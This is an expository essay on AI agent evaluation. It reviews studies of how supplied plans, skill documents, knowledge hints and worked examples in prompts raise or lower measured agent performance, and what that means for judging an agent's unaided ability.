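Programming agents usually receive a plan even when the user doesn't write one. The scaffold SWE-agent, which has a model repair faults in real software projects, includes one in its system prompt: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, patch the code, and check the patch. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) compared this plan with no plan and with six variations of it, using 21,120 runs from four models. The agents repaired fewer faults without the plan, and fewer still with a poor plan. Adding steps that good programmers would consider sensible, such as running the project's existing tests first, sometimes also made them do worse.

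An agent can therefore fail because the instructions it was given set out a poor plan. To show that the agent lacks the ability to carry out a plan, a tester needs some reason to think the plan is good for that agent.

The agents didn't always follow the plan. Liu and colleagues scored each run by how many of the prescribed phases it contained, how many of those came in the right order, and how much it did that wasn't in the plan. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least of the four models. Without a plan, the models used workflows from their training that partly overlapped with the plan. An agent that succeeds after reading a plan may therefore have used its own method, so the tester has to check what it did before crediting the plan.

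Stronger models may gain nothing measurable from a plan. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave three recent models 40 tasks, mostly simulated customer service, with and without a supplied plan. Across 1,080 complete runs, success rates with a plan differed from those without one by −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points. For the retail and airline tasks, every difference was compatible with no effect. However, the plans were rather weak hints. The two versions of the plan differed only in which of two useful records the agent should look up first, and either order was acceptable.

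Li and colleagues also warn that an agent may be following its instructions even if removing them barely changes its behaviour. In retail tasks, one model looked up record A first in 91% of runs when the plan put A first, and in 85% when it had no plan. When the plan put record B first instead, the model started with A in 0.3% of runs. It followed the plan closely, and the A-first plan made little difference only because it matched what the model would usually have done anyway.

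The model's behavior without a plan depended on how information was presented. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave the same model a list of a customer's orders and no plan. It looked up the first order on the list in 96.7% of runs, but when they reversed the list, it looked up the order that had been first in none of them. A tester who measures a plan's value by comparison with an unaided run therefore needs to present everything else the same way in both, and preferably repeat the comparison with more than one presentation.

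### When the method is not the obstacle

A plan also adds little if the agent cannot carry it out. The hardest task in Cybench took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. The guidance for that task named the type of attack to use, length extension, but no model could execute it.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle isolates this problem because a short method produces a long solution. A stack of *n* disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and then move the others on top of it. The player moves the smaller disks by applying the same method to a stack one disk shorter.

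In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^n − 1 moves, or 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, an early work on program search, points out that searching through sequences of moves soon becomes hopeless as disks are added, while the procedure that generates the right moves fits on three lines. A tester who includes that procedure in the prompt gives the agent the whole plan.

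*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this puzzle and three others. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined and then collapsed to zero. Supplying an explicit algorithm did not help, which suggests that working out the method was not the models' only difficulty.

Occasional errors are enough to explain this. If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete the seven-disk puzzle in 0.99^127, or 28%, of its attempts, and the ten-disk puzzle almost never. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the success rates are 88% and 36%. Telling such a model the algorithm it was already using would not change these rates.

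The length of the answer may also explain the failures. Shojaee and colleagues allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At ten tokens per move, a full solution for 13 disks would need about 82,000, so no model could have written it out, even if it could follow the method. This limit cannot explain failures on much smaller puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues also found that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left. This suggests that the models stopped for some reason other than running out of tokens, though a model might also stop early because it predicts that the full list of moves will be too long.

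The models in the study date from early 2025, so the sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what current models can do. The result also depends on the models having to write out every move. An agent that can run code could turn the three lines into a program that produces the moves without errors. Whether an agent appears able to carry out a plan may therefore depend on the tools a test gives it.

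A simple program can find the exact move at which an attempt at a puzzle like this goes wrong. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempting the seven-disk version after being told only the rules. Its first 22 moves were correct. On move 23 it tried to put a disk on top of a smaller one, and it kept making invalid moves until move 63, when it announced that it had finished. A model with no idea of the method would hardly have made 22 correct moves in a row, so this one mainly needed a way to keep track of the disks.

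## Instructions that supply facts, tool choices and procedures

The hinted prompt in the backup example gave the agent a list of steps and the name of a program, dbkeep. The name does not specify the order of the work, but without it, an agent that has never heard of dbkeep may not know where to start. Knowledge hints like this are harder to assess than plans because their value depends on what the agent could have found out itself.

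Suppose the tester adds one more sentence to that prompt. It could be any of these:

- "The error log is in /var/log/dbkeep." The agent could find this out by listing a few directories.
- "The key to the encrypted archive is 7731-blue." Nothing on the server reveals the key.
- "Use dbkeep, not the older copy script." Both programs are on the server, and the sentence settles which one to use.
- "Pause replication before a restore, or the copy will be inconsistent." Database administrators learn procedures like this on the job.

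Telling the agent where the log is only saves it a search, as with the card in Maisy's drawer, so a competent agent should manage without being told. The key resembles the safe's combination, because the agent could not open the archive until the tester supplied the key. The tool choice and the procedure are harder to classify, because an agent may already know them from its training or be able to look them up.

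### Facts that a model cannot guess

In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 260 small tasks, each with an arbitrary rule that a model could not guess, such as a made-up checksum or number encoding. They stated the rule only in a separate document. They tested four models on some or all of the tasks, and none solved any without the document. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 72% and the other three solved between 98% and 100%. Irrelevant documents of similar length left the score at zero, so the longer prompt did not cause the improvement.

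Many of these rules arguably belong in the goal specification. "Compute the checksum" is an incomplete task until the tester specifies which checksum, and an agent that isn't told has to guess what counts as success.

In a second test by Sha and colleagues, the help is closer to an ordinary knowledge hint. In its 18 tasks, the model must give details of particular scientific studies, such as the dose of a reagent or the size of a cohort. The goal is clear but the model lacks the facts. All four models scored zero without the relevant document and between 61% and 78% with it.

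The models also scored zero when a keyword search chose three documents for them from the whole library, although the library contained the right one. The search looked only at titles and returned irrelevant documents, such as a guide to monitoring software. So even when the environment contains a fact, the model may not receive it. These models answered once, without tools, and an agent that could run its own searches might have done better.

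The retrieved documents didn't help on programming and data tasks that the models could mostly do already. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 87% to 83% with them, and to 84% with irrelevant documents. Because the two drops were similar, the extra text itself was probably the distraction. But the retrieved documents came from the same title search, so many may have been off topic, and well-chosen ones might still have helped.

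### SkillsBench

Developers now routinely give agents documents of this kind, called *skills*. A skill is a folder of written instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference material. The harness shows the agent a short description of each skill, and the agent opens the skills that look relevant.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiment on how much skills help. They collected 87 tasks from eight fields. Most would take a human specialist one to four hours, and an automatic test checks whether the agent has passed. They tried 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, and ran each configuration on every task three times with the relevant skill documents and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

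The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without documents to 50.5% with them. All 18 configurations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Someone who took 50.5% as the agents' unaided pass rate would overstate it by about half.

A configuration that already passes most tasks has less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also report the *normalized gain*, a measure they take from Richard Hake's 1998 survey of physics teaching. It divides the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

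*g* = (pass rate with documents − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without)

With the documents, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness rose from 46.8% to 66.5%. Its normalized gain, the increase as a share of the largest possible increase, was (0.665 − 0.468) / (1 − 0.468), or 37.0%. MiniMax M3 gained more points, rising from 29.7% to 53.0%, but its normalized gain was only 33.2% because it started from a lower score. The average normalized gain over the 18 configurations was 25.5%.

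The benefit varied a great deal between fields.

| Field | Gain (points) | Without documents | With documents | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
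| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to training data that covers programming far better than, for example, scientific signal processing. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Some fields also have very few tasks, and the ranking depends on the measure used. By normalized gain, finance drops from fifth place to roughly level with mathematics at the bottom.

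Individual tasks show more clearly what the documents supplied. In one, the agent has to use river flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Agents without the document improvised, for example by picking a simple threshold, and passed 1.9% of the time. The document named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the functions that fit it, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%. Agents had the flow records in both cases, so the document supplied only a domain procedure.

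Another task concerns the holdings that hedge funds report to the US financial regulator. No agent passed it without help, but 68.5% of runs passed with the document, which explained how to query the regulator's database and how the filings are laid out. An agent with internet access could look these facts up, so whether the document is a shortcut or new information depends on the task's network setting. SkillsBench tasks specify full network access, a list of permitted sites or no access.

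In a third task, the agent has to create pivot tables in an Excel file. Codex loaded the data correctly but rearranged it by hand and never created a pivot table. The document explained how to create one with a particular programming library, and the average pass rate rose from 1.9% to 40.7%. The missing knowledge was which tool to use and how to use it.

With the documents, pass rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, though never by more than 7.4 points. In a task on adaptive cruise control, for instance, the document pointed agents towards a more elaborate method than the problem needed.

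In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested whether the level of detail matters by rewriting the documents for 30 of the tasks at several levels, from general principles to a checklist of concrete steps. Every version helped. GPT-5.5 passed 31.3% of runs with no document, 58.0% with the principles and 58.7% with the checklist. DeepSeek V4-Flash passed more runs with the principles (52.0%) than with the checklist (45.3%), but a difference of that size could be chance. A tester who reduces a hint to "general guidance" may therefore still be giving the agent most of the hint's benefit.

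### Expertise but not answers

Because a skill document could contain the solution to a task, Li and colleagues require it to give expertise for a whole class of problems and never the answer to one of them. Contributors are supposed to draw on existing skills or earlier professional experience instead of writing a document to fit the task. The task's instructions never name the skill to use. An automatic check rejects documents that contain filenames, paths or unexplained numbers specific to the task, commands copied from the reference solution, or expected outputs. Maintainers review the documents that pass. Of 400 submitted tasks, 87 passed the whole process.

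*SkillBuffBench* (2026) also bans task outputs, task-specific paths and constants, and commands that solve a single instance. *SkillRevise* (2026), which is about improving skills written by models, applies a similar rule by letting paths and values from a particular task stay in a skill only as something to discover or check. For example, "The prices are in column F" would become an instruction to read the header row and find the price column, which still gives the agent a hint but leaves it to find the fact itself.

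The SkillsBench rule bars answers from the documents but still lets them specify the goal. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks where documents helped most. In one, the document gave the exact file format that the automatic test inspects, and in others it described a property that the test checks for. If an agent without the document had no other way to learn these requirements, it may have failed for that reason. Some of the gain would then come from filling gaps in the task description, and the study does not separate that part from the rest.

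Li and colleagues also chose tasks in a way that favours large effects. They rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks on which the documents made no measurable difference. In a checklist, they asked contributors for tasks that are "significantly easier with Skills". They also picked high-quality documents, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the team's own scale, compared with 6.2 for skills in general circulation. The average gain of 16.6 points is a fair summary of these 87 tasks, but it would therefore be too high an estimate for tasks and documents picked at random.

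This selection matters less to a tester worried about hints than to someone deciding whether to buy skills. SkillsBench shows that a page or two of accurate know-how can move a task from almost certain failure to likely success with the same goal, tools and model, but it cannot show how often this happens in other tests.

### Documents that agents write for themselves

An agent that already had the knowledge in the document should be able to write a useful one itself. Li and colleagues tested this with three configurations. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote skill documents, but was told not to solve the task. A new session of the same model then attempted the task with only those documents.

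| Configuration | No documents | Self-written documents | Curated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with documents they had written themselves than with no documents. Something in the procedure must have lowered their scores, because missing expertise can't explain the drop. The models may have lacked expertise that the curated documents supplied, but the agents without documents had the same training, so worthless notes should have left scores about the same.

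Li and colleagues read through a small number of runs. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs they checked, the agent never listed, opened or mentioned the self-written documents, so their content cannot have affected the outcome. In the Claude Code runs, the writing and solving sessions shared a single trial. On one task, converting a 3D model, the writing session worked out a correct solution but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. It then used up the trial before the solving session could produce anything.

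Some agents did use their documents and did worse as a result. One document stated that the coordinates of a scanned object were in millimetres, and the solving agent relied on it and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated document warned against this assumption. However, Li and colleagues later changed the test to also accept answers based on millimetres, so the task description seems to have been ambiguous. The clearest success was also weak evidence, because the writing agent had inspected the web application it would later have to repair. Its "skill" named the faulty components and listed the page elements that the test would check. The rule for curated documents would have excluded such an answer key.

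The size of the loss also seems to depend on the set-up. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss was only 1.3 points in an earlier version of SkillsBench.

*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026), a study of financial tasks, avoids some of these problems. Agents built investment portfolios, assessed risks and analysed company accounts, and each answer was scored from 0 to 100. Agents wrote their own documents for use within the same run, and loaded them in nearly 98% of cases. Across eight models, the average score was 36.6 with no documents and 37.1 with self-written ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Writing the documents used up some of the 12 turns allowed in each run and doubled the typical number of tokens.

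Bek and colleagues then ran a smaller experiment with four models, this time without cutting long documents short. Documents the agents wrote themselves raised the score by 3.9 points over having no documents, and comparable human-written documents raised it by another 6.6 points. If the two differences can be added together, the agents' own documents gave them a little over a third of the benefit of the human ones. The models evidently knew part of what the human documents contained. The remaining 6.6 points may not all come from financial expertise, because the human authors wrote their documents for this benchmark and knew what the tasks would require.

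Models can also write good documents for other models to use. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) used 382 workplace tasks to compare handcrafted skill documents with ones drafted by a language model. The drafted documents often worked as well as the handcrafted ones or better. On the data-science tasks, GPT 5.4 passed 42% with no document, 47% with a handcrafted one and 55% with a drafted one. These results strongly suggest that useful procedures don't have to come from people. They don't show that each model could have written its own, since a small model may have been using documents drafted by a larger one.

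The gains in this study were small, averaging 2.8 points even when Belikova and colleagues counted only the better of the two documents for each model, which slightly overstates how much the documents help. The models answered in a single attempt, without tools or retries, so they could not carry out a procedure step by step and correct their mistakes.

### Knowledge or tools

Skill folders often contain scripts as well as text, so when a whole folder improves an agent's score, it is hard to tell which of the two helped. Bek and colleagues tested them separately, giving the agent the documents without specialised tools in one condition and the tools without documents in another. The table gives the average scores over all tasks and for three types of task.

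| Task | Neither | Documents only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 36.6 | 42.2 | 56.1 | 52.8 |
| Risk identification | 2.3 | 38.2 | 2.9 | 33.2 |
| Stress testing | 1.7 | 8.6 | 46.9 | 28.1 |
| Constrained portfolio optimization | 14.8 | 17.6 | 62.9 | 50.5 |

Overall, the tools added 19.5 points and the documents only 5.6. Stress testing and portfolio optimization require precise arithmetic on large tables, such as a grid of 900 numbers describing how 30 shares move together. A model that copies such a table into its own text tends to get a few digits wrong, whereas a script can read the original. Agents with both tools and documents did worse than agents with tools alone, perhaps because reading used up some of their 12 turns. They also had less direct access to the tools.

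Installing a tool is different from naming one that is already available. If the tester installs a program only for the instructed test, the agent is working in a different environment, and its success shows what it could do with better tools. In the backup example, dbkeep was on the server in every run, so only its name was a hint. A tester who compares runs "with skills" and "without skills", and supplies the scripts only when the text is included, changes both the instructions and the environment.

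### When the environment can teach the same lesson

The offensive-security study by Chacko and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving an agent documents on how to attack different kinds of target. It reanalyses 180 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 hacking challenges. The tools stayed the same, while the amount of guidance ranged from none to about 4,000 lines. The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs (77.8%) with no guidance and in 39 of 45 (86.7%) with all of it.

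Chacko and colleagues suggest that good feedback can replace written know-how. In these challenges the tools return precise, structured results within seconds, and the agent learns at once whether an attack has worked, so it can discover by trial and error much of what a document would contain. If so, the agent can find out many domain procedures during the task, as it can with the location of the log in the backup example. Documents would matter most where mistakes go unnoticed, as when a flood estimate looks reasonable but uses the wrong distribution.

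The idea is sensible, but the data hardly test it. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points, which includes the average gain in SkillsBench. As Chacko and colleagues acknowledge, the agent also succeeded so often without guidance that it had little room to improve. The documents closed 8.9 of the remaining 22.2 points, a normalized gain of 40%, compared with an average of 25.5% in SkillsBench. Scores on the seven cybersecurity tasks in the current version of SkillsBench rose by 18.9 points with guidance. The study is too small to show whether hints matter in this field.

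One result does fit the idea that extra knowledge can mislead. On a challenge that required measuring tiny timing differences, the agent succeeded in none of its three runs without guidance, two with a focused set of attack templates, and only one with the full collection. The additional notes had led it towards a technique unsuited to such attacks. With three runs per condition, this is only an illustration.

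### Information about what the tester will check

Documents raised the score in the risk-identification row of the finance table from 2.3 to 38.2, but the automatic test for that task accepted only four labels, word for word, and the document listed them. In a second harness, agents used labels outside the list 85% of the time without the document and 34% of the time with it. Bek and colleagues later corrected the scoring so that an answer no longer had to match the exact wording. Among the six models that ran without serious technical failures, the gain from the full package of documents and tools then shrank from 37.6 points to 7.9. Most of the original gain therefore came from the list of accepted labels, a part of the goal specification that agents without the document never received, rather than from financial knowledge.

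Isayama, Apsay and colleagues, in *ContextEval*, varied this sort of information on purpose. They had GPT-4o-mini tune machine-learning programs by choosing their *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that somebody has to fix before training. The model proposed settings, saw the resulting score and tried again, ten times in all. The experimenters switched four things on or off independently:

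- a description of the task, copied from the competition it came from
- the formula for the score
- the permitted range of each setting
- a longer history, showing the last five attempts instead of only the latest

Isayama and colleagues ran each of the 16 versions of the prompt three times from each of three starting points (good, middling and poor), for a total of 144 runs on each of four prediction problems. They measured the outcome as *regret*, where 0 matches the best of 256 reference settings and 1 matches the worst.

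The task description lowered regret on all four problems, but by no more than 0.037. The formula changed regret by −0.015 to +0.032, and the permitted ranges changed it by −0.029 to +0.010. The longer history raised regret in every case, by 0.019 to 0.263, mostly after a poor or middling start. With so few repetitions, the small effects may be noise, and Isayama and colleagues present them only as descriptive.

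Giving the model the permitted ranges had a much clearer effect on whether it stayed within them. The number of proposals outside the range fell from 243 to 0 on one problem, from 133 to 5 on another and from 6 to 0 on a third, but only from 60 to 52 on the fourth. Staying within the ranges did not improve scores, partly because the software moved any forbidden value to the nearest permitted one, so violations carried no penalty.

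The formula's small effect is more surprising. Without the formula or the task description, the prompt included a number called "score" but did not specify whether the model should raise or lower it. A model learning from the score should have struggled. Isayama and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini mostly proposed values typical for such programs, whatever the results. This would also explain why it quickly repaired bad settings but seldom improved good ones. A stronger model that used the feedback would probably depend more on knowing what the score meant.

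Most agent tests, unlike this one, count breaking a limit as failure. Under that rule, the permitted ranges would have decided the result of many runs. A tester who removed them from the instructions as unnecessary help would have mistaken an agent's ignorance of the limits for a lack of ability.

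## Worked demonstrations and prompts revised against the test

A solved example that a tester puts in the prompt to show the output format can also contain a plan or a fact that isn't in the instructions.

### What one demonstration contains

ReAct, a prompting method from 2022, has an agent alternate between writing thoughts and taking actions. In the original tests in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, each prompt contained two solved chores followed by a new one. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) reproduces part of such a prompt. The solved chore in the excerpt is to put a spray bottle on the toilet, and the new one is to put a soap bottle in the toilet.

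| In the demonstration | What it conveys |
|---|---|
| Commands such as "go to cabinet 1", with the game's replies | Output format |
| An object to fetch and a place to put it | Kind of task |
| A thought: find and take the bottle, then put it on the toilet | Subgoals (plan hint) |
| The commands, in an order that works | Order of actions (plan hint) |
| A thought that lists likely places, such as the cabinets and sink basins, to check one by one | Where and how to search (knowledge hint) |
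| A first cabinet that contains a soap bottle | Where such objects turn up in this game (knowledge hint) |

The first two rows cover what the task is and how the agent enters its moves, which the tester could also explain in the instructions. The other rows help the agent solve the task. For an agent with several software tools, the fourth row would show which tools to call and in what order. The soap bottle in the last row is from the example, and the new room may have a different layout, but an agent that has to find a soap bottle now has a reason to try the cabinets first.

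### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Demonstrations can raise a score in two ways, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls task recognition and task learning. Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. In *task recognition*, a model trained on many labelled reviews only has to identify the familiar task, and can then use what it learned in training.

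Now suppose the labels are "0" and "1", and the prompt doesn't explain them. The model has to work out from the examples which number goes with which kind of review. This is *task learning*, because the model picks up a connection between inputs and labels that it could not have known beforehand.

Pan and colleagues also define pure recognition formally. If the examples pair inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ with labels *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ, then

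*p*(*y* | new input, the pairs) = *p*(*y* | new input, the inputs, the labels)

The prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear, but not on how they are paired. Researchers can therefore test for recognition by mislabeling the examples and checking whether the model does worse.

### Examples with wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran this test on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They used six models, the largest being GPT-3, and usually put 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered the scores of nearly all models by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

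Random labels are a fairly mild test, since about half of them are correct when there are two options. Min and colleagues therefore made every label wrong for two of the models. In three of four comparisons, the examples kept between 92% and 100% of their benefit. In the fourth, performance dropped by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the text. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing what the texts looked like and which answers were possible.

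Pan and colleagues found that this depends on the size of the model. They compared correct labels, random labels and abstract labels such as numbers on 16 classification datasets, using three families of models. With random labels, even a model with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 5 points after eight examples, but larger models and more examples helped little. With abstract labels, small models did poorly and large ones kept improving. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct labels.

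Even small models could recognise a task, but only large ones could learn a new set of labels. How much the large ones learned is less clear. A model that learns that "1" means "positive" still relies on its existing ability to tell a good review from a bad one, and Pan and colleagues concede that some of what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition.

These models are now several generations old, and wrong labels seem to do much more harm to some newer ones. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) appears to vary the share of correct examples from 0% to 100%. Qwen2.5 32B scored 37.3 when none of the examples were correct, 79.1 when it had no examples, and 99.2 when all were correct. Correct examples did not always help. The small model Gemma-4 2B scored 52.7 without examples and only 28.8 when all of them were correct.

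*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) looked for the two processes inside models by examining *attention heads*, the components that determine how much each earlier word affects what the model computes next. The heads most involved in recognition gave more weight to the labels in the examples, while those most involved in learning gave more weight to the new question. This difference supports treating recognition and learning as separate processes, although attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a head does.

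An example helps a model recognise a task only if it fits that task better than it fits others. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), models had to complete pairs such as a company and a person associated with it. An example using a company whose founder also runs it would not show whether the task is to name the founder or the person in charge. The study tested models on the same questions with two sets of ten examples, one ambiguous and one that identified the task. Models scored higher with the identifying examples, and the difference generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

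In a prompt like this, the examples help specify the goal. Without them, the prompt would not define what counts as a correct answer unless the tester described the relation in words.

### Examples with wrong reasoning

The examples in a chain-of-thought prompt include written steps, so they could also teach a method. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this with examples whose steps made no sense.

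In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6, which also gives 39. The table shows how well a version of GPT-3 did on 800 school-level problems when given different kinds of examples.

| Examples in the prompt | Correct answers |
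|---|---|
| Answers only, no steps | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps about the right problem | 39.5% |
| Valid steps in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Steps about a different problem | 11.0% |

Wang, Min and colleagues emphasise that examples with invalid steps preserved over 80% of the score achieved with valid ones. They preserved about 73% of the improvement over examples without steps. When the model reached the right answer, its own steps were almost always sound, so it wasn't imitating the invalid reasoning and must already have been able to solve such problems. The examples mainly prompted it to write out steps that were relevant to the problem and in a sensible order.

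Newer models reason step by step when told to, so worked examples help less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with and without examples on two sets of mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

The examples raised scores by changing how models formatted their responses, not by improving their reasoning. The scoring program took the last number in each response as the answer, even if the boxed answer was a different number. Models that had seen examples tended to end with the answer, so the program read their responses correctly. Once Cheng and colleagues made the program read the box, most of the stronger models did as well or better without examples.

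Weaker models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still solved significantly more problems with examples after the correction, perhaps because they could not produce the intermediate steps by themselves. The strongest model tested, Qwen2.5-72B, did about as well when meaningless characters replaced half of each example. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore worked examples.

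That can't be true in general, because examples sometimes make strong models worse. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied *reasoning models*, which are trained to work at length before answering. For each test question, they searched a large collection for the most similar solved problems and put those in the prompt, with full solutions by the strong model DeepSeek-R1. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On difficult science questions, accuracy fell by up to 8 points.

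The models had copied steps that didn't apply. In one case, the solved problem and the new one both used the digits 1 to 8. The worked solution split the digits into two groups with sums of about 18, and the model did the same in the new problem, which was about divisibility by 22. In another case, the worked solution ruled out choosing two neighbouring chairs. The new problem ruled out only three in a row, but the model applied the stricter rule.

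The examples still contained useful ideas. Wang, Liang and colleagues had models compare the example problem with the new one, write down which techniques carried over, and then solve the new problem without seeing the example's solution. In effect, the models used the demonstration to write their own plan hints. GPT-4.1 scored 48% on the competition problems with this procedure, up from 34% with no help.

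*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) suggests another reason why good solutions can make poor examples. A model may benefit most from steps it can follow, even if a stronger model would write better ones. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the results for the models that Wang, Liang and colleagues tested, because two of the five had trained on DeepSeek-R1's own solutions and should have found the style familiar.

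The number of examples also affects performance, but not predictably. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) had five models sort 200 news articles into four categories after seeing zero to eight examples. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | No examples | One | Two | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
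| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

A tester who tried only zero examples and one example would conclude that Llama 3.1 8B couldn't do the task without an example and that Llama 3.3 70B did it best without one. Dwivedi and Soni used a fixed set of examples for each count, so some of these differences in score may reflect which examples they picked. They also had to fix their scoring program, which had missed correct answers inside longer sentences. The fix raised one model's measured score by up to 206%.

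An instructed test with examples can therefore overstate an agent's ability if the examples supply a method it lacked, or understate it if they distract the agent.

### How close an agent's example has to be

Unlike models answering a single question, agents also depend on examples to learn what their environment accepts. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had language models plan chores for VirtualHome, a simulated household. Each prompt contained one solved chore. Their system chose the one, out of 204, whose title was most similar to the new task, such as "shave" for "apply lotion".

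When an example similar to the task was replaced with the same example for every task, the share of Codex's plans that the VirtualHome simulator could carry out fell from 78.57% to 50.86%, and GPT-3's share fell from 73.05% to 60.82%. A similar example shows the model which actions the simulator supports. Without one, a model asked to order a pizza might plan to search for a shop and check out a shopping cart, actions that VirtualHome may not support. The human-written plans for such chores have the agent walk to a computer, switch it on and type.

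A plan that the simulator can carry out may still be wrong. GPT-2 produced executable plans more often than much larger models did when none of them had the system's other aids, mostly because it ignored the task and repeated the example. Huang and colleagues compared the plans made with the fixed example to human-written plans, but did not have people judge whether they were correct. For Codex, the overlap with human-written plans fell only from 24.7% to 22.8% when the fixed example replaced the similar one. The similar example apparently did more to make the plans fit the simulator than to improve their content.

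Verma and colleagues tested how similar ReAct's examples have to be to the new task. AlfWorld has six types of chore, including putting an object somewhere, heating it and cleaning it. ReAct's prompts always use two examples of the same type as the new chore. Verma and colleagues replaced one or both with examples of another type, although the types share many actions.

| Model | Both examples of the same type | One of another type | Both of another type |
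|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60% | 6.6% |

Replacing both examples with ones for a different type of task sharply lowered every model's score, but replacing only one had mixed effects. For most of these models, a single example of the right type helped a lot. Examples of a similar task were often not enough. When the examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to do the same with two, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

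Verma and colleagues also replaced the thoughts in the examples with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before or better, while Claude 3 Opus fell from 56.6% to 30%. They conclude that ReAct didn't work because of the written guidance. But the examples still included every successful command in order, so a model could infer the plan from the actions. The experiment shows that most of the models didn't need the plan in words, but it doesn't show that they could complete the tasks without being given a plan.

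None of the variations removed the examples altogether. An example of the wrong type may be worse than none if the agent copies it, so the near-zero scores don't show what these agents could have done without examples. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current agents may be much less sensitive to such changes.

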